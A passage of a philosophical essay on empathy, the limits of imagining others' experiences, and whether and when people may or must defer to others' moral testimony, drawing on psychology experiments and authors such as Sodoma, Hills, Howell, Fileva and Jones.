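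Something like this seems to happen when sighted people put on blindfolds to find out what blindness is like. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven reported in 2015 that people who had simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of working and living independently. A blindfold gives a fair idea of the first few minutes of blindness, but most blind people have had years to learn how to get around. Thomas's claim is strongest for experiences like blindness, whose meaning depends on how long they last and what came before, and weaker for a short episode of a familiar kind, such as a night of toothache.

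### Alice and the stranger's comment

Sodoma asks what a hearer should do about testimony of oppression, her term for claims that something is, or contributes to, a form of oppression. Her standard example is "The stranger's comment was sexist." She sets aside reports of what happened or how it felt, so her subject is the third kind of claim the interrogated man might make, that something was a wrong, although she leaves open whether words like "sexist" are strictly moral. Her hearers do not belong to the oppressed group. They have a basic understanding of the oppression and want to learn more, but cannot immediately see why the speaker is right. Peter fits this description fairly well.

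In Sodoma's main case, Alice is waiting for friends at a bar. A man she has never met looks her up and down, says "Nice dress" in a suggestive tone, and walks on to his table. Alice feels self-conscious, uneasy and angry. Her anger suggests that something offensive has happened. It also keeps her attention on the details, reminds her of similar incidents, and makes her ask whether the anger is justified. She decides it is, because the comment belongs to a pattern of harassment, objectification and violence against women. Sodoma borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage that nobody can see by examining a single wire.

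Alice's friend Ben arrives and at first cannot see what was sexist about the remark. He tries to imagine the situation from her point of view and begins to feel angry too. His anger, like hers, directs his attention, reminds him of things he has seen, and prompts him to check whether the situation warrants it. He comes to see for himself why the remark was sexist.

Sodoma defines empathy as imagining another person's situation from that person's point of view, feeling an emotion in response, and taking this emotion to match the other person's. Ben could have asked Alice to justify her claim, but Sodoma thinks this has drawbacks. The speaker may be absent or busy. Having to explain one's oppression to people who may reject the explanation is tiring and can hurt. Some speakers also understand an incident well enough to recognise it but cannot explain how it fits into the wider pattern. A hearer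 can empathise without the speaker being present or having to explain anything.

### The case for trying to understand

Ben could also have deferred to Alice. Sodoma thinks he could not have done this while also trying to see the matter for himself, because deferring would base his belief on Alice's word, and seeing for himself would base it on the features of the remark. He could do one after the other, but if he defers first, he will have settled on a belief and have less reason to keep inquiring. If he first tries to understand and fails, he will be less inclined to believe her.

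Sodoma gives two main reasons to try to understand. One is that empathy can change a hearer's mind. A man with an unconscious prejudice against women's complaints may discount Alice's word, but anger he feels himself is harder to discount. The other is that understanding lets Ben explain to others why the remark was sexist and recognise similar remarks without asking Alice each time. Because he reached the belief through an emotion, he is also more likely to speak up when he next hears a man talk like that. If he had merely taken the belief from Alice, it might stay unconnected to his feelings and motives, and he might forget it.

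Sodoma notes warnings from Monika Betzler and Simon Keller, and from L. A. Paul, that empathy can also corrupt a hearer's own perspective. If Alice had misheard the man, Ben might have adopted her mistake along with her anger. Checking whether the anger is justified gives him some protection, and Sodoma suggests that a hearer who tries to understand is less likely to accept a false claim than one who defers.

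### Carl and the limits of empathy

Then Carl joins them. He also imagines himself in Alice's situation, but instead of feeling angry, he feels pleased to have received a compliment. So he cannot see why the remark was sexist, and he thinks Alice has overreacted.

Sodoma explains that this can happen because Carl doesn't know some important fact about Alice's situation, or knows it and fails to use it. He may also overlook differences between himself and Alice, or let his expectations decide what he feels. Hearers outside an oppressed group are especially likely to make these mistakes, because past experience affects what people can imagine in detail and how they react to it. They may also lack the right words. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a man who tried to imagine Carmita Wood's situation would have had the same trouble describing it as she did. Even when the words exist,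 people in comfortable positions sometimes refuse to learn them.

Carl's failed attempt leaves him worse off than if he hadn't tried. Following the philosopher Olivia Bailey, Sodoma argues that people trust their own ability to assess a situation, so Carl now has what looks to him like evidence against Alice. Before, he merely didn't see her point, but now he thinks he knows what it was like to be her, and that it was quite nice. If he had deferred to her immediately, he would have had a true belief.

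Deferring can also benefit the speaker. Listeners often give members of oppressed groups less credence than they deserve, and over time this can make people doubt their own judgement. If Carl took Alice's word without seeing her point, he would show that he considers her a reliable judge of sexism. Sodoma adds that this helps Alice only if she knows he is deferring and believes that he trusts her judgement. If he agreed because he thought it was his duty, that would do little to reassure her.

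### Sodoma's conclusion

Sodoma thinks hearers should try to understand, and she has answers to most of the arguments for deferring. Carl probably overlooked something, which he could avoid by paying closer attention and finding out more. He only has to see that the remark is offensive given how men often treat women, and he can do that without knowing what it is like to be a woman. He also doesn't need to know much about Alice's temperament, because most people would react badly to being oppressed. And a friend who comes to share and endorse her anger reassures her about her judgement at least as well as one who defers.

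But she concludes that hearers should not wait until they understand testimony of oppression before accepting it, though they should try to understand it by empathising with the speaker. Carl should have the humility to consider that his failure to understand may be his own fault. If he cannot bring himself to believe Alice, he can at least accept what she said, which means using it as a premise when he reasons and decides. For example, he could decline to invite the stranger over to their table and keep trying to see what Alice saw.

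This view seems roughly right, though some of her replies to the case for deference are stronger than others. The advice to pay closer attention doesn't help Carl much, because he thinks he already has. Ben and Carl both imagined the scene and noticed how they felt, and neither could tell from the feeling alone whether he had got it right. Carl needs some other reason to doubt his result, and the obvious one is that Alice, who has far more experience of such remarks, disagrees with him.

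The point that Ben needn't know what it is like to be a woman is more convincing, but it also makes empathy less important. His anger made him look for a connection between the remark and a pattern of harassment, but it did not give him the facts about that pattern. If he mainly had to make that connection, he could have done so by knowing about the pattern, perhaps without feeling angry at all.

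Sodoma admits that a different order is also defensible. Hearers who defer first may never try to understand, while those who try to understand first may end up like Carl. She recommends trying to understand first because she thinks understanding oppression is so important, but says deference may be best for people who know they struggle with empathy or humility. Peter seems to be one of these people, so he has good reason to accept the women's judgement and look for the explanation later.

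### Taking a perspective and getting one

Sodoma's cases are imaginary, so they don't show how often real people resemble Carl. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether trying to take someone's perspective helps people judge what that person thinks or feels. The researchers first described eight of their tests to 336 people online, each of whom read about one. About 68 per cent predicted that participants told to take the other person's perspective would do significantly better than participants given no special instruction.

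The first 15 experiments compared 1,103 people in these two conditions. Most used standard tests of reading strangers, such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or telling real smiles from fake ones. The instructed group tried harder to adopt the other person's perspective and took longer to answer, but was slightly less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.40). Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. However, the instruction clearly helped in one experiment with fake smiles.

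A photograph reveals little about a stranger, so the next nine experiments used people who had at least talked to each other, and who in several cases were romantic partners. The main comparison covered 825 people, who predicted which activities, films, jokes or opinions the other person would favour. Perspective-takers did slightly worse (a difference of 0.16) on one measure, the gap between predicted and actual ratings. There was no reliable difference on two other measures. Over all 25 experiments, the effect of perspective-taking on accuracy was −0.23.

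In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues also tested whether it helps to ask the other person. They recruited 104 heterosexual couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, then made their predictions in a separate place.

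| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Correlation with partner's answers | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 0.50 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 0.39 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 0.66 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 0.65 | 14.45 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 0.81 | 14.80 |

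Asking about everything raised the number of exact answers by 1.5 standard deviations compared with using any strategy, a very large effect. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Imagining the partner's day did not help on any measure, and it significantly widened the gap between predicted and actual ratings.

People predictably did better after hearing the answers. But people in every group thought they had done much better than they had, and their confidence did not differ reliably between groups. Those who had imagined their partner's day did not realize that they knew less than those who had asked. Carl is in the same position when he trusts his own sense of what it was like to be Alice.

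These experiments tested whether telling people to try harder to imagine another person's mind adds anything. They don't show that such imagining is useless, because people in the comparison groups were also judging someone else's thoughts or feelings and so were presumably taking that person's perspective to some extent already. Most of the experiments concerned passing emotions and everyday tastes, and none asked anyone to imagine being disabled or tortured. They therefore didn't test whether people do still worse with such unfamiliar experiences, as one might expect.

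A later review by the same researchers, Epley and Eyal's *Through a looking glass darkly* (2019), supports this. It examined research on how people understand other minds and concluded that taking another person's perspective probably increases accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that getting that perspective directly is the most widely effective method. The introduction to *Be Mindwise*, an extract from Epley's book, adds that taking the other side's perspective in a conflict can push the two sides further apart.

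### Borrowed forecasts

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) reports two experiments in which undergraduates predicted how they would react to a five-minute speed date (25 people) or to an evaluation by their peers (88 people). Those who knew only how another undergraduate had reacted to the event made more accurate predictions than those who had information about the event itself.

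According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, each woman in the speed-dating study met one of eight men. Beforehand she saw either his profile and photograph or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her own date with him. After predicting how much she would enjoy the date, she saw the other information too, so that all the women knew the same things before their dates. National Geographic gives the number of women as 33 rather than 25, perhaps because the first woman to meet each man had no earlier report to see. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the overall gain in accuracy at 30 to 60 per cent.

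Hardly anyone seems to have learned that imagining an experience is not the better way to predict it. According to Discover Magazine's *In terms of enjoyment other people know you better than you do*, 84 per cent of the women still believed that they would predict their enjoyment of a future date better from information that let them imagine it. Independent judges made the same mistake.

These results support a patient who asks people who have been through chemotherapy what it was like, instead of imagining it from a list of side effects. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) quotes Gilbert as saying that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself. That claim goes well beyond the experiments, which involved a short date and an evaluation, and it depends on how alike the two people are. The reports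 in these experiments came from fellow undergraduates, who probably wanted similar things from an evening. A white man who wants to predict how he would feel when the police stop his car may do best to ask another white man, but he will not find out how the same stop feels to a Black man. Most cases of deference involve people who differ in some such way, and then the hearer is trying to learn about the speaker's feelings rather than predict his own.

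### Judging pain from outside

People may find suffering especially hard to imagine when they are comfortable. Psychologists call this an empathy gap. In 2011 Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald reported five studies of social pain, the pain of shame or exclusion. In four, the researchers made some participants feel excluded and then asked everyone to judge how much such experiences hurt. Participants who had not been excluded gave lower estimates. In the fifth, teachers who were feeling social pain thought emotional bullying hurt more than other teachers did, and they recommended more help for victims and harsher punishment for bullies.

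The gap also affected participants' judgements of their own past pain. This complicates Thomas's emphasis on memory. If people tend to forget how bad pain was once it has ended, a survivor may remember what happened but underestimate how much it hurt. However, the studies used mild and brief exclusion, and memories of torture or years of contempt may not fade in the same way.

In four experiments published the same year, Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein asked people to judge interrogation methods, some while feeling a mild version of the discomfort involved. For instance, tired people judged sleep deprivation, and cold people judged exposure to cold. Those in discomfort were more likely to call the method torture or consider it unethical. The researchers concluded from the fourth experiment that comfortable people underestimate the pain, rather than that people in discomfort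 exaggerate it. They noted that the people who write the rules on interrogation are usually comfortable.

The torture experiments are the closest match to the case of the interrogated man, but they give only limited support to the second premise. A student's tiredness is far milder than the effects of a week without sleep, yet even this slight overlap changed what people thought. This suggests that hearers can imagine an experience better while going through something similar. But most hearers judge such matters when they are warm and rested, and cannot feel what they are leaving out.

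### Feelings and wrongs

Eyal and colleagues mostly scored guesses against a known answer, such as what a partner had said about London. Gilbert and colleagues scored guesses against how much a woman later said she had enjoyed her date. Nobody has a comparable answer key for whether an act was wrong. Alice's own opinion can't serve as one, because the hearer wants to know whether it is correct.

A hearer can therefore judge feelings very accurately and still misjudge the act. Sodoma mentions a fourth friend, Carla, who succeeds in feeling Alice's anger but decides on reflection that the situation does not justify it. Carla would do well on a test of empathy but still not see that the remark was sexist. A better idea of Alice's feelings wouldn't help her, because she has to think again about what the remark meant. Ben might guess that Alice was mildly annoyed when she was furious, but still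 recognize that the remark was sexist because he knows how it fits with the way men treat women.

So the second premise holds better for some of a speaker's claims than for others. Hearers who rely on imagination alone are poor at judging what an experience was like and how bad it was, and they often don't notice their mistakes. They should ask about these things and believe the answer unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. They need the speaker's word less on whether someone acted wrongly, since a hearer who knows enough of the other facts may see the wrong for himself, as Ben did.

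But a mistake about what someone feels can lead to a moral mistake, as it did with the manager. Torture is the clearest example, since legal definitions of it nearly always refer to how severe the pain is. An official may know the law very well and still approve keeping a prisoner awake for a week because he imagines it as a series of bad nights.

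## Whether a moral claim may be believed on another's word

The café owner may hesitate to take the customer's word on a moral question, even if the customer knows something that the owner cannot learn through imagination. Peter hesitated to take the women's word, and many philosophers have some sympathy with him. They would take a plumber's word about why the sink is blocked, but they are uneasy about taking anyone's word about what is right. The third premise, that a person may accept a moral claim on someone else's word, fails if this unease has a good basis that also applies to cases like the owner's.

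### Why it seems odd

Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that instantly answers moral questions, such as whether the pleasure of eating a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal. Most people use a map app without hesitation, but Howell thinks something would be wrong with relying on Google Morals even if everybody knew it was reliable. Similarly, Fileva says nobody minds if a diner who can't be bothered to work out the tip lets a friend do it, but people expect her at least to try to think through a moral question herself.

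The unease also seems to grow with time. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen imagines learning from someone about the mating habits of arctic foxes in Kamchatka. Nobody would object if, twenty years later, he still believed what he was told only because that person had said so. But it would be disappointing if that person's word were still his only reason for believing that hunting the foxes to extinction was wrong.

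Pessimists about moral testimony think that relying on it is worse in itself than relying on other testimony, and optimists deny this. Few pessimists think that adults should never rely on moral testimony. Fileva defends a moderate pessimism, on which there is a presumption against handing one's moral reasoning to someone else but none against doing the same with ordinary facts. Good reasons can overturn the presumption, for instance when a person is very drunk or, as David Enoch has argued, when a mistake would be grave.

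Believing a moral claim on another's word seems odd, but not, it seems, because nobody has moral knowledge to pass on. Hills points out that people who thought nobody had such knowledge ought to stop making moral judgements altogether. But those who refuse moral testimony usually want to make up their own minds, so they must think there is something to be right about.

### Understanding and character

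Hills's own explanation is that a person who takes a moral claim on trust may gain knowledge but misses something more valuable. Suppose a woman believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. She may know that it is wrong, but she would have to ask her friend again to find out whether she may eat oysters. She lacks what Hills calls moral understanding, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason for the conclusion, both in the original case and in cases that are similar but not identical. People usually have to acquire these abilities by practice.

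Hills thinks understanding also affects how much credit people deserve. Kant thought that a shopkeeper's giving the right change had moral worth if he did it out of duty, but not if he did it out of self-interest. Hills thinks it also lacks moral worth if he does it because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but in her view he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

Howell is not convinced. He imagines Sally and Bobby, who both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said to, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which seems a good reason. Hills could answer that Sally still doesn't know what is wrong with lying. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue more convincingly, in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, that testimony can pass on reasons as well as conclusions. A worker may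 learn from a colleague that solidarity with other union members is a reason to strike now. She can then strike out of solidarity, even if she cannot see why it outweighs everything else in this case and would have to ask again next time. If Jones and Schroeter are right, someone can act for the right reason without the understanding Hills describes.

Howell looks for the problem in the person's character instead. He thinks that a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, and that testimony supplies only the belief. Someone may accept on a critic's word that *Aida* is a great opera and feel nothing when she hears it. Similarly, a man who learns from the app that he should give a lot of money to the needy may have no wish to do it. His need to ask may also show that he lacked the feelings that would have led him to the answer. Howell contrasts Urkel with Ursula. Urkel can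 argue expertly from moral premises, but he has no moral intuitions and gets the premises from the app. Ursula is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks, although by Hills's standard Urkel is the one with understanding.

Hills replies that a belief taken on trust may be a first step towards virtue, with the feelings and the connections to other beliefs coming later. The café owner is past that first step, because she put the sign up out of kindness and doesn't want to hurt anyone. When she learns that it hurts people, she already has a motive to act on what she has learned. Howell's worry is much more serious for someone who has to ask whether hurting people matters.

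Fileva rejects both explanations because people often judge without understanding or without feeling, and nobody minds as long as the judgement is their own. For example, many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the same five. Even philosophers have trouble explaining the difference, yet few tell people to distrust their intuitions. Someone can also judge that a distant disaster is terrible without feeling distressed. Fileva accepts that a perfectly wise person would have both the understanding and the feelings, but she thinks people can fall short of that without doing anything inappropriate. She concludes that deference bothers people because it relies on someone else's understanding or feelings.

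Knutzen raises a different objection to Hills's explanation. If people should think for themselves in order to gain understanding, they have less reason to do so when they are unlikely to gain it. Someone who will probably never understand the ethics of torture should then defer more readily about torture than about eating meat, and people with little education should generally defer more than philosophers. Knutzen finds this implausible and undemocratic. The objection seems fair about people in general but less persuasive about Peter, who has tried and repeatedly failed to see what the women see. That seems to give him less reason to wait until he understands for himself.

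### Finding someone who knows

Another explanation concerns the adviser rather than the hearer's mind or character. According to Fileva, Sarah McGrath's 2011 article on moral expertise raises the possibility that there are no moral experts, or that we don't know who they are. Anyone can check a forecaster's record against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's record, it seems, a person must already know which moral judgements are correct, in which case she hardly needs the adviser.

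Howell thinks it is less difficult to identify a reliable moral adviser than it looks. A hearer can test an adviser on questions she can judge herself and then trust the adviser on others. People also rely on physicists whose work only a few other physicists could check. Howell doesn't think moral disagreement explains why moral deference seems odd, either. Hardly anyone disputes that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet a person who had to take someone's word for it would seem, if anything, odder than one who deferred on a controversial question.

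Hills adds that a hearer only needs an adviser who is right about the question at hand, with "the right experience and good judgement". That suits the café owner, who is looking for someone who knows what it is like to be non-binary in public. Experience is also easier to check than wisdom, though a person can have plenty of experience and poor judgement.

### Morality as shared work

Fileva and Knutzen both think the unease has more to do with what people owe each other. Fileva says Western societies treat morality as collective governance, in which everyone has a duty, as well as a right, to help work out what is true. We leave physics to physicists because most people's opinions would not improve it. On moral questions we expect each person to contribute arguments and intuitions, so we discourage the habit of relying on other people's. Fileva quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's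 *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgement for years and realises at the end that he can't even say he made his own mistakes.

Knutzen finds four values behind the ideal of thinking for oneself:

- **Justifying oneself to others.** If Tammy believes something about eating meat because Sam told her, she can only send anyone who asks her why to Sam.
- **Correcting mistakes.** Accepted moral norms are often wrong, and a community is more likely to notice if its members think independently. When everyone defers, one person's error can spread to all of them.
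- **Seeing the point of the rules.** Knutzen imagines a society that makes people hop on one foot at bus stops and ostracises anyone who refuses. Moral rules have similarly heavy penalties, and people who live under them should be able to see what they are for.
- **Reasoning well.** A belief taken on trust comes without connections to other beliefs, so it is less useful when a new case comes up.

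These are good reasons not to make a habit of deferring, and to keep thinking after one has deferred. They give much less reason to disbelieve someone on a particular occasion, as Knutzen himself says. He thinks what sustains a moral belief matters more than how it began, and he finds it plausible that Peter ought to defer.

Fileva's account even contains a reason to take the customer's word. She says that everyone should be consulted because no person or group can be expected to take every perspective into account properly. But consulting people about what only they have been through is of little use if everyone else then goes by their own first impression. The customer cannot contribute what they know about such signs unless somebody believes them.

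### What optimists say

Paulina Sliwa, a leading optimist, thinks pessimists rely on misleading examples. Hills reports her point that some of these examples involve people who don't know whether it is wrong to kill the innocent or right to help the needy. Sliwa finds their ignorance troubling but sees nothing wrong with their asking. Fileva replies that deference also seems problematic on complex questions, where ignorance isn't shameful. Fileva also raises a possible dilemma for Sliwa, who accepts that relying on testimony about controversial matters is a problem in any field. If something is wrong with people who ask about obvious matters, and they shouldn't rely on testimony about controversial ones, it isn't clear what they may ask about.

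When a moral claim depends on an experience someone hasn't shared, her ignorance of it need not be a sign that something is wrong with her. A decent and intelligent person may have no idea, for example, that a mermaid on a toilet door could hurt anyone. The claim may also be fairly uncontroversial among people who know much about the subject.

Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, is willing to suppose that moral deference is less than ideal, but she treats whether it can provide knowledge as a separate question and thinks it plainly can. In one of her examples, Mark thinks the Black students at his wealthy university were silly to occupy the president's office. Nathan, a Black student of his, tells him that people say racist things to Black students there every day and that the occupation was right. Harman thinks Mark can come to know on Nathan's word that it was right, because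 people sometimes have better access to the moral truth through what they have experienced. Her general point is sound, but Nathan makes two different claims in the example. His experience makes him an excellent source on the daily remarks. Whether they justified the occupation also depends on what else the students had tried, and Mark could find that out in other ways.

Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, goes further than most optimists about moral testimony. He argues that it can justify belief in the same way as ordinary testimony, as when a child justifiably believes that Jupiter is the largest planet because a teacher says so. He then defends, as a view worth taking seriously, the claim that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. Part of his evidence is that there are child prodigies in mathematics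 but none in morality, which he thinks would be surprising if people could work out moral truths by intuition alone. But children also lack experiences, such as nursing a dying parent or depending on an employer, that nobody needs in order to be good at algebra. The absence of moral prodigies therefore supports the first premise, that experience teaches something about morality, at least as well as it supports his view. His more modest claim, that moral testimony can justify a belief, doesn't depend on prodigies and seems right.

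Jones and Schroeter give the reply that best fits Peter. They think moral competence is probably a patchwork, so someone who judges questions of justice well in public life may judge them badly within a family. People who assume that their competence extends everywhere tend to adopt the slogan "convince me, or you must be wrong". Jones and Schroeter describe a dean on a committee to appoint a philosopher. The philosophers tell him which candidate is best, but he can't feel the force of their arguments. He threatens to block the appointment, which he thinks is conscientious and they think is obstructive.

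Peter reasons like the dean. He thought he had to see for himself that an applicant was sexist before he could endorse a veto. Jones and Schroeter point out that members of a community often have to decide things together, and can't exclude everyone who lacks competence on some part of the question. If a member can accept a reason on someone else's word, he can take part responsibly in a decision he could not have reached alone. If Jones and Schroeter are right, Peter could have learned from the women that the applicant was sexist and endorsed the veto for that reason.

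### What the café owner is missing

Most pessimists object only to pure deference, so Pearlman and Williams avoid much of the dispute by treating the owner's deference as impure. If what an experience is like counts as non-moral information, the owner's deference is impure by definition, because someone who can't have the experience never has all the information. But that doesn't show the deference is harmless. Fileva calls deference impure when the hearer relies on the speaker *only* because the speaker knows much more about the non-moral facts. In that case, the hearer would presumably reach the same conclusion herself if she knew them too. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the owner would agree with the customer if she had all the customer's information, and the answer depends on what the customer is claiming.

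If the customer says that seeing the sign makes them feel like the punchline of a joke, they are reporting what the experience is like. The owner can believe this without moral deference, just as she would believe someone who said they had a toothache.

Suppose the customer tells the owner that it is worse than she would think, and that they now avoid places with such signs. As with the manager and his sick employee, the customer is mostly giving her information about how bad it is for them. The exception is if she privately thinks the customer is oversensitive but accepts on their word that the hurt deserves to be taken seriously.

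Suppose the customer says that the sign is demeaning, which is close to saying that it wrongs people. One owner learns that strangers often ask non-binary people what they are, and that there is a long history of treating them as freaks, and she immediately sees the problem. She lacked only facts, so her deference would have been impure if she had believed the customer before learning them. Another owner, who is in Peter's position, hears all this and still thinks that a superhero is a compliment. If she believes the customer anyway, she is relying on the customer's judgement that these facts make the sign demeaning. She may still lack the feeling itself, so her deference might count as impure by McGrath's definition, but pessimists would object to it for the same reason they object to pure deference.

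Finally, suppose the customer says that she should take the sign down. She needs hardly any moral insight to see this, because a joke on a door is obviously not worth hurting people for. But if the café were in a children's hospital and the mermaid cheered up frightened patients, the owner would have to weigh the children's pleasure against the harm to non-binary visitors. The customer knows more than she does about the harm but probably less about the children, and their experience doesn't make them better at weighing the two. If she let the customer do the weighing, she would be deferring on a moral question without the usual reason for it.

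So the owner mostly lacks information, and the pessimists' objections matter mainly when she has the information and still can't see the wrong. But there is no sharp line between information and insight. Someone who says "It made me feel like a freak" is reporting a feeling and also saying something about how the sign treats people, so a hearer who takes in the whole remark gains some information and some insight.

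### The understanding objection

Pearlman and Williams accept that the owner may have to believe the customer without seeing why they are right. Hills's ideas suggest an objection to this:

1. Someone who believes a moral claim only on another person's word doesn't understand why it is true.
2. People should not believe a moral claim unless they understand why it is true.
3. So the owner should not believe, only on the customer's word, that the sign is harmful.

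Hills would not accept the second premise as it stands. She compares a person who lacks moral understanding with one who lacks self-control. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he can't stop may do better to have none. Likewise, some people should practise judging for themselves, and others should find someone who can tell them what to do. On her view, trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable, which is compatible with the third premise of the argument for deference. Only the strict form of the objection threatens that premise.

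Pearlman and Williams reply to each premise. They say the requirement to understand is too demanding. The owner can't have the experience of being non-binary, so she can't fully understand the moral reasons that depend on it. They add that people are too limited to understand the grounds of most of their beliefs. Members of a philosophy department, for example, trust the other departments of their university without mastering those departments' subjects, and Pearlman and Williams think sharing knowledge this way is valuable in itself.

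This reply is only partly successful. If the owner can't understand, a strict pessimist may say she should suspend judgement. Pearlman and Williams also seem to exaggerate how much she cannot understand. None of the abilities on Hills's list requires a person to have had the experience. With time and a good explanation, the owner could probably learn to say why the sign is demeaning and to recognise similar signs, even if she never knows how it feels to see one. Their point about limits is stronger. The owner has a café to run, and the customer has no time to explain. If people could believe only the moral claims they already understood, they would remain ignorant of most wrongs outside their own experience, including some they could later understand.

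Pearlman and Williams reject the claim that the owner understands nothing. They say she can tell from who is speaking, and about what, that the trouble has to do with how people treat those who are non-binary. They compare this to believing that something is wrong because it is racist, and doubt that people usually need a further explanation.

But the owner has learned where the reason lies rather than what it is. Suppose she wants to replace the mermaid with a sign that says "Whatever, just wash your hands". Someone who understood the complaint could judge whether this was any better, but she can't, because she doesn't know whether the customer minded the imaginary creatures or the joke. The comparison with racism works for people who already know a good deal about racism, and an owner who has barely heard of non-binary people doesn't have the equivalent knowledge. She does know a reason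 second-hand, as Jones and Schroeter describe, and can take the sign down because it demeans people. That answers the objection that she would be acting for the wrong reason, but she still lacks understanding in Hills's sense.

The strict objection therefore fails because its second premise is too demanding, not because the owner understands more than she seems to. She may take the customer's word, but Knutzen's point about time still applies to her. It would be odd if, after running the café for another twenty years, she could tell a new employee only that a customer once said so.

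### Whether the customer can give reasons

An anonymous reviewer posed a further dilemma to Pearlman and Williams. If the customer can give reasons for a claim, the owner can judge those reasons and need not defer. If the customer can't give any, the owner has no motive to believe the claim.

Pearlman and Williams agree that people like the customer can usually give reasons, but they don't think this makes deference unnecessary. A hearer without the experience may not be able to follow the reasons, as Peter could not. The speaker may also lack the time or the wish to explain. A hearer may ask, but Pearlman and Williams think she must be ready to accept a refusal, because asking marginalised people for an explanation can easily become insisting on one. This seems right. People often rely on a doctor who could explain a diagnosis but has other patients waiting, and nobody thinks they should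 refuse to believe it until they hear the explanation.

They are less successful with speakers who can't give reasons. When they turn to this half of the dilemma, they repeat the question about speakers who can, so they never quite address it. They then answer that the exchange between two people can give one of them a reason to trust the other when there is little other evidence. The customer gives the owner such a reason by speaking from first-hand experience and assuring her that the sign is harmful.

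A speaker can be credible without being able to explain. Howell's Ursula, for example, reliably recommends the right thing to others but would be bad at saying why. An experienced nurse may likewise be worth believing when she says that a patient's family has had enough for one day, even if she can't say how she knows. But Ursula and the nurse are credible because they are usually right, and giving an assurance doesn't make anyone usually right. Most of the customer's credibility has to come from their experience, and only for claims that experience bears on. If the same customer assured the owner just as earnestly that she ought to stop serving veal, the fact that they are non-binary would give her no reason to believe it.

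## Accounts of when deference is permitted or owed

The café owner may take the customer's word, but whether she must is a separate question. Some philosophers think people must sometimes defer, but they disagree about whom to defer to, on what subjects, and why. Some think the hearer should believe the speaker because the speaker is probably right, and others think doubting the speaker would be wrong in itself.

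### Thomas on listening

In *Moral Deference* (1993), Laurence Thomas's doubts about imagination lead him to argue that when people belong to a group their society unjustly values less than others, listeners should presume they are right about the experiences that come with belonging to it. He limits this presumption to speakers of good will who know what they are talking about, so it doesn't cover a man who invents an insult to get a colleague sacked. Good evidence can also override it. The hearer may end up disagreeing, but he shouldn't begin by giving his own guess the same weight as the speaker's account.

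On Thomas's view, the white employee whom a colleague called articulate can't dismiss her Black co-worker's hurt merely because she imagined the scene and felt pleased. She would need another reason, such as learning that the colleague had said something quite different.

Thomas also wants the hearer to listen for what mattered to the speaker, so a person who says "I believe you" and changes the subject has honoured the presumption but done little else that he asks for. He treats this listening as preparation for bearing witness to another person's pain, which someone does when she has earned enough trust to tell others about the pain in the way the sufferer would want. The white employee might one day explain to their manager why the remark hurts, if her co-worker is happy for her to do so.

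This rule is sensible for reports of what an experience was like and how bad it was, which are hard for others to imagine accurately. It is less clear that a hearer should extend the same presumption to the speaker's view of what the manager should do about it.

### Jones on trust

Jones bases deference on evidence about the particular speaker. Peter knows that he often misses sexism, and after two years in the house he has had plenty of chances to see how carefully the women use the word. If they are careful, he has good reason to trust their judgement over his own. The fact that they are women matters only because it has probably given them more practice at recognising sexism. In a passage that Chamberlain quotes, Jones declines to assume that marginalised people are "always, or even generally, in the best position" to understand social relations.

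Jones allows that people can also gain the relevant experience by choice, so a man who has spent ten years handling harassment complaints for a union might deserve Peter's trust. Peter might not have reason to trust a woman who had never given the subject much thought. He would also lose his reason to trust one of the women if he learned that she had a grudge against an applicant. The café owner is in a harder position than Peter because she has never met the customer. Jones thinks that trust between strangers can be justified, but the owner has only the customer's apparent sincerity and experience to go on.

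Wiland is willing to assume that Peter should have believed the women, but doubts that anything follows about what Peter should have done. Peter could have agreed that the applicants were sexist and still preferred to live in a house that decided by majority vote. Similarly, an academic might leave a department in which every member can veto an appointment, without thinking that any colleague had behaved irresponsibly. Wiland takes Jones to be discussing testimony about what the moral principles are, whether they apply and how much they matter. A person can know all that and still not know what to do, so Wiland prefers to speak of trusting advice.

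Jones admits that she had treated advice and testimony as if there were no important difference between them. Her case about Chinese friends involves the advice "You should join the political movement", while Peter hears only that some men are sexist. But she maintains that testimony is more fundamental. Believing the women would have kept Peter in the house and let him identify with the group's decision, which she counts as a kind of internal action. Testimony can also teach people what matters long before they can act on it. A girl whose great-aunt tells her what it was like to be a servant may have no use for the knowledge until she employs a cleaner thirty years later.

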